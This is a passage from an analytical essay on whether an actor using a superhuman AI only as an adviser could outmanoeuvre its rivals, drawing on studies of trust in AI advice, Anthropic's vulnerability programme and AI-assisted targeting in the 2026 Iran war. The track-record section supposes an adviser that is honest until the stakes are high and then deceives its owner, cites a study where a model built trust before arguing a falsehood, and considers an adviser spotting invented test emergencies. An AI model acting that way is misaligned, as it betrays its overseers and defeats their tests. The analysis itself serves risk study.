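Accepted offers created more joint gain when players had made them with the AI's recommendations than when they had made them alone, but players often changed or ignored the recommendations. They had only 60 seconds per turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the AI, so a ministry with weeks to prepare might make better use of it. The effect of recommendations could also be anywhere from about −7 to +8 points, a range that includes the AI's whole advantage over people, so the experiment can't show that advice is useless. Since everyone had the same AI, it also didn't test what happens when only one side has it.

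Some negotiation goals conflict, however good the adviser is. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents. Friendly agents reached agreement more often but took a smaller share when they did, and forceful agents took a larger share. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that AI agents negotiating supply contracts captured 95.4% of the possible joint gain when delay cost nothing, but lost 21% to 34% of it by haggling too long when delay was costly. In negotiations like these, a cleverer adviser would have little joint gain left to discover, and pausing to consult it could make the delay worse.

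### Whether rivals would combine

Dividing rivals matters only if they would otherwise unite. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states tend to combine against the strongest one. No authority above states can protect them, so each has to protect itself. A weaker state that helps the strongest one win may become its next victim, so it is safer joining the other weak states or building up its own forces. Political scientists call this balancing, and call joining the stronger side bandwagoning.

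In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats rather than power alone. A state seems more threatening if it is strong, close by, equipped to attack and apparently aggressive. In Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979, Walt found far more balancing than bandwagoning, or siding with the threatening state. Advice could do more to prevent balancing under this theory than if states responded to power alone, because an adviser might help its owner to look less aggressive.

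The best-known evidence that states combine against a dominant power comes from European history, including the coalitions that defeated Napoleon and, later, Germany in two world wars. But in *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), Jack Levy and William Thompson found that over five centuries, European states often combined against the leading land power but did so much less often against the leading sea power. When naval strength was more concentrated, they were more likely to ally with the leading sea power. This could help explain why no comparable coalition has formed against the United States since the Cold War.

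The evidence from outside modern Europe is less favourable to Waltz. William Wohlforth and colleagues studied eight other international systems across more than 2,000 years in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007). They found no general tendency towards balance, and in some of those systems one state came to rule all the others. In China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC. Neither an advice-only actor nor its rivals can therefore assume that the rivals would unite in time.

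### Dividing rivals and making promises

Human advisers helped Qin succeed, partly by dividing its rivals. According to traditional Chinese histories, the Qin minister Zhang Yi promised the state of Chu 600 li of land, a large territory, if it broke its alliance with Qi. After Chu did so, Zhang said he had promised only six li. Chu attacked Qin in anger and lost. The details may be legend, but a messenger can carry out this kind of deception alone if the other side is willing to believe the offer.

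A superhuman adviser could help the holder prevent a coalition because resisting a strong state is a burden each rival would rather leave to others. Suppose there are three rivals and any two could stop the holder together. If each independently has a 70% chance of joining the resistance, at least two will join 78% of the time. If the adviser finds offers or arguments that reduce each rival's chance to 30%, that falls to 22%. But the rivals' decisions aren't independent. When one joins, the others have more reason to follow, and a rival that discovers the scheme can warn the others.

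The holder of superhuman advice would have difficulty getting allies to believe its promises. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon described a commitment problem, in which states can't reach a deal that would benefit both because one of them will later have a reason to break it. An ally might help the holder in return for a promise of lasting independence, but nothing would force the holder to keep that promise once it could dominate everyone. A cautious ally would foresee this, and would have more reason to worry the better it knew the adviser to be.

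The adviser could design promises that don't depend on trust. The holder might pay in advance, host its ally's troops at its bases or share control of a new weapon. Giving the ally access to the adviser would be even more convincing, but it would end the holder's exclusive access. These measures work because they reduce the holder's power to betray its ally, so a fully credible promise would leave the holder without a decisive strategic advantage over that ally.

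Some governments will accept a weaker promise. They may need help against a nearer enemy, expect to leave office before the danger arrives, or misjudge that danger. Prussia stayed out of the war against Napoleon in 1805, when he was offering it Hanover, and he defeated it the next year. Napoleon kept his enemies divided for several years, but a broad coalition defeated him in 1813 and 1814.

An actor with superhuman advice that divides its rivals still has to defeat or absorb them one at a time, and each victory gives the remaining rivals a stronger reason to unite. Qin came to rule China more than a century after its first major reforms. An actor relying only on advice would have to finish before its lead ended, or be so strong by then that its rivals couldn't combine against it even with advisers of their own.

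## Experiments on following advice that cannot be checked

A plan to keep three rivals from uniting for ten years might be more useful to an advice-only actor than any weapon design. But a minister can only find out whether the plan is right by following it. Rejecting such advice wastes the adviser's most ambitious answers, while accepting it means relying on an adviser that nobody can supervise. Experiments can measure how often people follow advice they cannot check, although none has involved a superhuman adviser or a decision this large.

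### How long an answer takes to check

An advice-only actor can use answers that are easy to check without trusting the adviser, even when those answers are extremely hard to find. For example, by July 2026 a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that formulas of a certain kind can always be reversed to recover the inputs from the outputs. A mathematician can check a counterexample just by confirming that the formulas are of the right kind and that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The program Lean can check every step of a long proof, though people still have to make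 sure that it is checking the theorem they care about.

People can test a machine design in stages. Suppose a navy puts a sensor through four tests costing $1 million, $5 million, $20 million and $100 million, and a bad design has a 50% chance of failing each one. The navy would spend an average of $21 million testing a bad design, instead of the $126 million it would spend running all four tests. One bad design in 16 would still pass all four.

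A grand strategy may take years to succeed or fail. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) describes the feedback on strategic decisions as delayed and noisy. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim took ten business plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a start-up programme and had GPT-3.5, an early language model, write its own version of each. Investors were at least as interested in the AI's versions as in the originals. But this measured opinion, and a plan can impress investors long before anyone knows whether it makes money. Even ten years later, a minister whose rivals had failed to unite might not know whether the strategy had kept them apart. Barak and Edelman's imaginary AI chief executive would give much the same kind of strategic advice.

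### Aversion and appreciation

Statistical formulas have outperformed human experts at many kinds of forecasting since at least the 1950s, yet people often prefer the experts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested one possible reason in five studies. In one task, participants estimated each American state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model was off by about four ranks on average, and the participants by about eight. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus.

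People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both the model's results and a human's, and the model had done better for 83% of them. They were still among the least likely to choose the model. Small mistakes by the model reduced their confidence in it, while larger mistakes by people had little consistent effect on their confidence in people.

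*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference among people who had not seen the algorithm fail. Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice that it was 163 pounds, and guessed again. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice if told it came from an algorithm, and 30% if told it came from people.

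Together, these results suggest that a new adviser would start with a good deal of trust and could lose it quickly. This is a problem even for an honest and superhuman adviser, because some of its answers have to be probabilities. If it gives ten events a 90% chance each, at least one will probably not happen, and a cabinet may trust the adviser less as a result.

Officials may also give advice less weight than other people do. Logg and colleagues asked 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public to make the same estimates with the same advice. The professionals largely ignored it, whatever its source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The comparison covers only three forecasts, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them, so the size of the difference in accuracy is uncertain.

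### Officers identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had 9,000 adults in nine countries decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After each decision, most participants received a randomly right or wrong recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Participants switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where a key feature of the aircraft could be completely hidden. Being unable to check the advice seems to have made them only slightly more willing to follow it.

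In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

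The cadets were much worse at accepting correct advice. In the easier rounds, the AI contradicted a cadet's first answer 516 times, and in 229 of those cases (44.4%) the AI was right and the cadet rejected its advice. That percentage understates how often cadets rejected correct advice, because the 516 cases include the AI's wrong recommendations. The cadets followed wrong advice 20 times, and if that was about 8.3% of the wrong recommendations, there were roughly 240 of them. This leaves about 275 correct recommendations, of which the cadets rejected more than 80%. By the same calculation, the public rejected nearly 90%. The cadets' tendency to reject most advice may largely explain why they were good at resisting bad advice.

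Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have been confident in their first answers rather than distrustful of the AI. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests evidence of reliability could persuade officers to listen. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

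People have died both because crews rejected correct information from automated systems and because they relied on incorrect information. In 1988 the combat system on an American warship, the USS Vincennes, correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. In 2003 errors in the Patriot air-defence missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute those accidents partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

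### Advice from language models

People seem far more willing to follow a language model when they can consult it before committing to an answer. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot secretly programmed to give some wrong answers. In an experiment with 359 participants, people who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with people who had no chatbot, and wrong advice lowered it by 15, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

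In a trial published in August 2026, expert users fell between the puzzle solvers and the cadets. Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each about skin disease (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from medical sources, and then could change their answers. Nobody told them whether the model was right. Across 736 pairs of decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

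When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer in 110 of 171 cases. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. The error rates were therefore almost equal, at 36% and 35%.

| People receiving AI advice | Wrong advice accepted (%) | Correct advice rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle solvers who consulted a chatbot | 79.8 | 7.3 |
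| Physicians | 35.4 | 35.7 |
| West Point cadets | 8.3 | over 80 |
| Members of the public identifying aircraft | 18.2 | nearly 90 |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because the puzzle solvers' figures include cases in which they would have given the chatbot's answer anyway. The physicians, cadets and members of the public all committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which might explain part of the difference. A government could require its ministers to do the same, but judging by these figures, the ministers would probably then reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

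Physicians who always followed the model would have done better than those who used their judgement. They would have corrected all 171 errors and lost all 48 right answers, for an accuracy of 87.5%. Using judgement protected physicians from some of the model's mistakes but led them to reject even more of its correct advice. A superhuman adviser would be wrong less often, so using judgement of this quality instead of always following the advice would lower accuracy even more.

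People's stated opinions of an adviser are a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But they made similar charitable donations whether an AI, a human or nobody had advised them. One possible reason is that the AI and the humans recommended almost the same amounts.

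### What a track record can prove

A minister who can't check a strategy might still trust an adviser that has been right before. Suppose it answers 20 questions correctly in a row. A perfect adviser would certainly do this, while one that is right 80% of the time would have about a 1.15% chance (0.8²⁰). The perfect adviser is therefore about 87 times as likely to produce this record.

But the record is no evidence against an adviser that is honest until the stakes are high, because such an adviser would also answer all 20 questions correctly. Suppose the minister initially gives a 50% chance that the adviser is always right, a 49% chance that it is right 80% of the time, and a 1% chance that it will deceive its owner when the stakes are high enough. After 20 correct answers, these chances become about 97%, 1.1% and 1.9%. The probability of deception nearly doubles because the correct answers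 make it much less likely that the adviser is right only 80% of the time.

The adviser in the hypothetical case is honest, but its holder doesn't know this and has to allow for deception. The same problem arises without deception if the adviser is excellent on familiar questions and poor on unprecedented ones. A track record comes mostly from questions that people can settle quickly, such as whether a program runs or a shipment arrives. If each strategic judgement took five years to prove right or wrong, testing 20 in succession would take a century.

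*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people learn from a track record only if somebody tells them the right answers. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. Helpful models always argued for the right answer, and unhelpful ones for the wrong answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful models 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the unhelpful models persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful ones 38%. The paper concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

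One of these experiments also shows how an adviser could exploit a good record. With 24 of the participants, the model was right in four conversations and then argued for a false claim in the fifth. It shifted their confidence about as far as helpful models did on average across true and false claims. The questions had only two possible answers and the participants were students, so the experiment may exaggerate how easily an adviser could mislead a cabinet.

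A holder could test for a deceptive adviser by inventing emergencies. If the adviser believed an invented emergency was real half the time, and gave itself away whenever it did, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding detection in ten tests. But a superhuman adviser might notice small inconsistencies in the story. If it were fooled only one time in 20, it would have a 60% chance of avoiding detection in all ten.

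### Refuse the advice or hand over the decision

A minister who follows only advice he or she can verify will still get proofs, programs and tested machines, but will not benefit from any strategic skill the adviser has beyond the human level. Accepting all the advice brings the full benefit if the adviser is as good as it seems. People would still give and carry out every order, so the government would remain an advice-only actor, but its leaders would no longer be making the decisions. Shaw describes a similar shift in control over decisions, from the person to the AI, in the puzzle experiments.

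The physicians' results favour accepting everything, but a government has more to lose from a single mistake. After 20 correct answers, the minister in the earlier example should be about 98% sure that the next high-stakes answer is right. That is enough if a failure would do 20 times as much harm as a success would do good, since the minister then needs to be only 95% sure. If a failure would do 100 times as much harm, as losing several cities might, the minister needs to be 99% sure and should refuse.

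A common response to advice that cannot be checked is to ask the adviser to explain it, but explanations often make people accept more advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations increased acceptance of both correct and incorrect recommendations. Chanda and colleagues cite studies in which citations, even randomly chosen ones, raised people's trust in an answer, and visual explanations made radiologists defer faster to both right and wrong diagnoses.

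Sources can be more useful, because readers can compare them with the answer. According to *Is That Clear?*, they have helped people to reject wrong answers from language models. In the physician trial, the model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians thought at least one passage supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But the physicians relied on this signal too heavily:

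| What the physician did | No passage seemed to support the model | At least one passage did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's correct answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Kept a correct answer when the model was wrong | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

When a passage seemed to support the model, physicians corrected 93 of their own mistakes and gave up 15 right answers, so the changes were far more often good than harmful. They gave up right answers after seeing passages that were about the right disease or drug but didn't prove the answer. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the passages at random or test the model without them, so the trial can't show that the passages caused either effect. A mistaken or dishonest superhuman adviser could presumably make its evidence look much more convincing than these passages did.

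Small trials have better support because they give people feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the participants earned a bonus for each right answer and immediately learned whether they had been right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, but they still accepted more than half of it.

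A minister could get some early feedback on a long strategy by asking the adviser what should happen in its first year. Suppose the adviser names five independent events, each 90% likely if the strategy is sound and 50% likely if it isn't. If all five happen, the evidence favours the strategy by about 19 to 1 ((0.9/0.5)⁵). But a strategy that is right about the first year can still be wrong about later ones, and a deceptive adviser would choose events that were going to happen anyway.

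Independent reviewers can also look for flaws. If three specialists each have a 40% chance of spotting a serious flaw, at least one will find it 78% of the time. But if each also objects to 20% of sound plans, and any one objection stops a plan, they will block 49% of the sound ones. Reviewers who know much less than the adviser are likely to object to many sound plans, because a plan better than anything they could have devised may look wrong to them.

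Some changes make people more willing to follow advice but no better able to check it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A cabinet might likewise accept a plan more readily if it could adjust the details. Small adjustments would do little harm to a forecast, but they could ruin a plan whose steps depend on one another, as partly followed advice did in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example.

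The holder could also ask only for plans that people can test one step at a time. This would rule out some of the adviser's best ideas, but the holder could stop as soon as a step failed. The approach would suit a programme to build sensors or win over an ally much better than a surprise attack, where a small trial could warn the rival.

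## Organisations already acting on machine advice

The physicians and cadets weighed one recommendation at a time. A large organisation with a superhuman adviser might receive thousands of useful answers a week, and its staff would have to check them, choose among them and carry them out. Software companies, armed forces and ordinary businesses already face milder versions of this problem. Some of their AI systems run tests or search databases on their own, but people still do much of the work that follows an answer.

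### From a reported flaw to an installed repair

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker misuse a program. Anthropic also scans open-source programs and reports what it finds to their maintainers, the people who look after the code, often as volunteers. According to a count by the security firm VulnCheck, Anthropic had marked 217 vulnerabilities as fixed in its public ledger and had reported another 4,866 to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

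A repair takes several steps. The model first produces a candidate, which may be a real flaw or a false alarm. As Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains, security specialists then reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report. The maintainers read the report, write a patch (a correction to the code), test it and release it. Users then have to install it. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) shows how many findings had reached each step by 2 November 2026:

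| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate produced by a model | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside security firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

No outside reviewer had yet looked at about five in six of the candidate findings, although Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so that they had time to write patches. Even if all 629 patches came in the seven months after the project began, maintainers were patching only about 90 findings a month. At that rate, they would need about four years to patch everything they had already received.

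Anthropic's total of 629 is much higher than the 217 in its ledger, perhaps because a finding's details appear in the ledger only after a period of confidentiality. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own software.

Installing a patch can take longer than writing one. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to deal with flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to deal with others. Those figures come from February 2026, before the surge in flaws found by AI. Such delays would help an advice-only actor that wanted to attack, because its rivals would be slow to fix the flaws its adviser found, but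 they would also make it harder for the actor to defend its own networks.

VulnCheck suspects that many of the findings are not very useful. According to its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. The low rate of exploitation is weak evidence of that, since flaws are found early so that they can be fixed before attackers use them. The curl result is more worrying, although it concerns a single project. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

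### Organisations that became much faster

Mozilla's work on security bugs in its Firefox browser shows how quickly an organisation can speed up. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 of these bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) puts the April figure at nearly 20 times the 2025 average.

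After Anthropic sent Mozilla a first batch of bugs in February, Mozilla built a system to find more, remove duplicates, rank the bugs by severity and track each one until users had the fix. Its engineers kept adjusting the system as bugs came in. The AI also wrote and ran a test that reproduced each suspected bug, so the engineers could easily check its advice. Within about two months, they were working faster than would have seemed possible a year earlier.

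Mozilla also had more than 100 people contributing code, while others tested fixes and managed releases, and it describes long working days. It doesn't say how many people did this work in 2025, so output per person could have risen much less than the number of fixes. Mozilla also had a head start because it already owned the code and the systems for testing it.

Microsoft increased its output of security fixes on a larger scale. Krebs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that the company fixed more flaws in October than in all of 2020, its previous record year. September's total of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the normal monthly number. But corporate customers often have to test each update before installing it, in case it breaks other software, so the faster output of fixes gave them more work.

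A better adviser could write more of the patches. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two leading models on repairing six difficult vulnerabilities. The models rarely closed every known route of attack while keeping the program's behaviour unchanged. A superhuman adviser would presumably manage this nearly every time, but people would still have to review, test and install the patches.

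A state that can give orders to its own engineers is more like Mozilla than like a volunteer maintainer. However, Mozilla was repeating a familiar task hundreds of times, and it could correct a bad patch with another one. A navy building its first seabed sensor network would have no such routine to speed up.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average, with the help of Palantir's AI-enabled military system, Maven. Within a month the total had reached 13,000.

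Armed forces can evidently act on an enormous number of recommendations in 24 hours when they already have the aircraft, missiles and trained crews. But that figure leaves out the years spent building the weapons and the weeks spent moving them into position. Planners had presumably chosen many of the targets in advance too. The figure is therefore weak evidence of the conversion time for a capability that doesn't exist yet.

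It is even weaker evidence about winning. The targets on the first day included Iran's supreme leader, yet nearly nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with success, and that the targeting systems don't address whether more strikes bring victory. A superhuman adviser could at least give an opinion on that question if asked.

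A strike on a school in Minab on the first day raised doubts about how well targets were being checked. It reportedly killed more than 120 children (The Yeshiva World, *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, 2026). Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, says the basic problem was a military intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. Press reports citing American officials blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as well as the outdated intelligence. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

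Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Neither statement covers how much time that human had or what information was available.

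A large military would have had enough staff to check targets carefully. Checking 1,000 targets for an hour each would take 125 analysts one eight-hour shift. But an analyst who spends that hour reading an outdated record may still wrongly approve the target, so somebody also has to obtain a recent photograph or ask a person who knows the area.

The same problem would affect an honest superhuman adviser. It might flag an old record and request a new image, but it couldn't detect a change that nobody had reported. Across 13,000 targets, one such error per thousand would mean 13 wrong strikes. After Minab, American commanders tightened their procedures and expanded their use of AI to verify intelligence, so they evidently expect machines to help with checking too.

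### Why most businesses have changed less

Ordinary businesses have been slower to change. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

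Profit is a poor measure of what a sole owner of the AI could gain, because competitors can buy the same AI. Suppose a product sells for 100 and costs 80 to make, and AI cuts the cost to 70. If every firm has the AI and competition pushes the price down to 90, each still earns 20 per sale. A firm that had the AI to itself could keep the old price and earn 30. McKinsey's figure also counts the companies that benefit, so it would stay flat even if those companies were benefiting more.

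Still, there are good reasons to expect a delay. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electricity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors provided less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took roughly another 20 years to reach half. Owners gained most once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, often in a new building. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that firms adopting a new technology first have to spend heavily on new processes and training, so their measured productivity can fall before it rises.

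Companies also choose not to act on good answers. In a survey of 1,300 security leaders by the software security company Chainguard, 66% of those at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion admitted to knowingly leaving serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies with revenue below $250 million (The IT Nerd, 2026, *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched*). The larger companies mainly blamed disruption to their operations and competing ways to earn revenue. Chainguard sells products that address this problem, so it has an interest in making it look serious, but the reasons are believable. A government acting on advice would also have to decide which existing work to interrupt.

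### Advice on how to reorganise

A determined actor could ask its superhuman adviser how to reorganise. Factory owners took decades to work out how to use electric motors, partly by trial and error, but an adviser might design the new factory layout in an afternoon. It could also suggest creating a new agency instead of reforming an old one, as the United States did to build the atomic bomb.

This reply is a strong one, and Mozilla's two months support it. But reorganising takes time too. If a project would take W months in the existing organisation, and r months of reorganising would make the work s times as fast, the total is

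r + W/s

months. With W = 24, r = 6 and s = 4, the project takes 12 months instead of 24. If reorganising takes 15 months, the total is 21, so the actor saves very little. However fast the new organisation is, the project can't finish in less than r, and an actor with a six-month lead might have no time for any reorganisation larger than Mozilla's.

An adviser could shorten r by avoiding some false starts, but not all of them, because some of the necessary knowledge comes out only when people try the new system, as Mozilla's engineers found. People also have to accept the changes, and the Pentagon only partly accepted GAO's recommendations. Even if leaders overruled officials who resisted, the adviser would still need to learn what those officials knew about their departments.

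### Weak advice or weak execution

Observation alone can't show how much better these organisations would do with better advice. Suppose, as a simplification, that a company profits from AI only if it gets good advice and can also carry it out, and that the two are independent. McKinsey's 37% could then be the product of 40% of companies getting good advice and 92.5% being able to use it, or the reverse. Perfect advice would raise the share to 92.5% in the first case, but only to 40% in the second.

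The Minab strike raises the same difficulty, because either a better recommendation or a better check might have prevented it. Anthropic's dashboard comes closer to separating the two, since outside firms judge whether a flaw is real before anyone tries to fix it. Even there, a maintainer may ignore a real flaw because it is trivial or because there is no time to fix it. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the small number of patches puzzling and complained that Anthropic had not released enough detail to explain it.

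Comparing fast organisations with slow ones doesn't solve the problem either. Mozilla had skilled engineers, its own code and early access to a strong model, and any of these could explain part of its success. To measure the effect of better advice, a researcher would have to randomly assign advice of different quality to similar organisations while keeping their staff and budgets the same. The trials with small businesses and textile mills came closest, but they compared advice or practical help with much less of it, rather than good advice with better advice.

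## Contests between advised humans and autonomous systems

An advice-only actor needs to carry out its plans only well enough to beat its rivals. Rivals with autonomous agents may have worse plans but carry them out without waiting for humans. No contest has yet pitted humans following superhuman advice against weaker autonomous agents across a wide range of tasks. The closest evidence comes from chess, trading, air combat and hacking, where machines acting alone have competed with people or replaced them.

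### The case for agents

Gwern bases the case for agents on both speed and learning. If a person accounts for half the delay in each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed, so removing the person can be worthwhile even if the machine is worse in other respects.

The argument from learning is that an agent can try something, see the result and improve on it. A robot arm moving at random would almost never grip anything, so recordings of random movements would contain hardly any successes to learn from. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, which became about as good as a professional by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

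But AlphaGo did that learning on a simulated board. Developers could train an adviser the same way and then restrict it to answering questions. The argument is stronger for wars and alliances, which nobody can simulate reliably. An agent acting in them sees the results at once, while an adviser has to wait for someone to report them.

Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI chief executive would add much. This is less reassuring than it sounds for an actor who uses AI only for advice, because the AI engineers in their comparison do more than advise. Their category of "short-term AI" includes systems that drive cars and execute trades.

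### What approval costs

Suppose a system produces 10,000 decisions a day and a person can review 50, spending just under ten minutes on each. Approving every decision would take 200 reviewers. At $100,000 each, they would cost $20 million a year. A large state could easily afford that, but a faction might struggle to find 200 people it trusted.

Delay is a bigger problem than expense when each decision depends on the one before. If all 10,000 decisions are independent, the 200 reviewers finish in a day. If the decisions form 20 chains of 500, only 20 reviewers can work at a time, so the work takes ten days even if more reviewers are hired.

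Reviewers also make mistakes. If a system makes 10,000 decisions and 1% are wrong, reviewers who catch half of the errors but reject 2% of the good decisions will stop 50 bad decisions and 198 good ones. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* calls human intervention in such cases an "asymmetric error channel", because people have fewer chances to improve a machine's choices as it gets better but can still spoil them. Review may still be worthwhile if one of the 50 bad decisions would have started a war. The paper adds that people can remain useful for setting objectives and handling exceptions.

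An owner could have people review only the most important decisions. If that meant one in 50, four reviewers would be enough, but the machine would carry out the other 9,800 decisions without approval and would therefore be an autonomous agent. A machine can also become autonomous without anyone choosing it. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and saw signs that their workload was leading them to approve actions without properly checking them.

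### Copying a rival's strategy

In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Paul Christiano applies a similar idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that for any strategy an AI with harmful goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable one that would win them about as much influence. He explained in the comments that he meant this as a premise for other arguments.

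Wei Dai, another participant, objected that people can't copy a strategy that is too complex or subtle for them to understand, and that an AI that respects its user's mistakes would do worse than one that doesn't. Christiano replied that the user doesn't have to give narrow instructions, such as to start a car company. The user could ask the AI to make money and keep the user in control of it, or to acquire influence that the user could later use for any purpose.

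That reply depends on an AI that can act for its user. An advice-only actor can ask its AI for the same strategies, but its staff have to carry them out, and some strategies don't work at human speed. A rival with autonomous systems can respond to each network intrusion within a second, or copy an agent onto thousands of computers in an afternoon. People can't react that fast, and they take months to recruit and train.

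A rival that moves first can also make copying useless. If its agents disable a country's communications in an opening attack, knowing how to do the same won't help that country much. Threats are hard to copy because a reckless rival may not believe that a government that cares about its cities would carry out a threat of mutual destruction.

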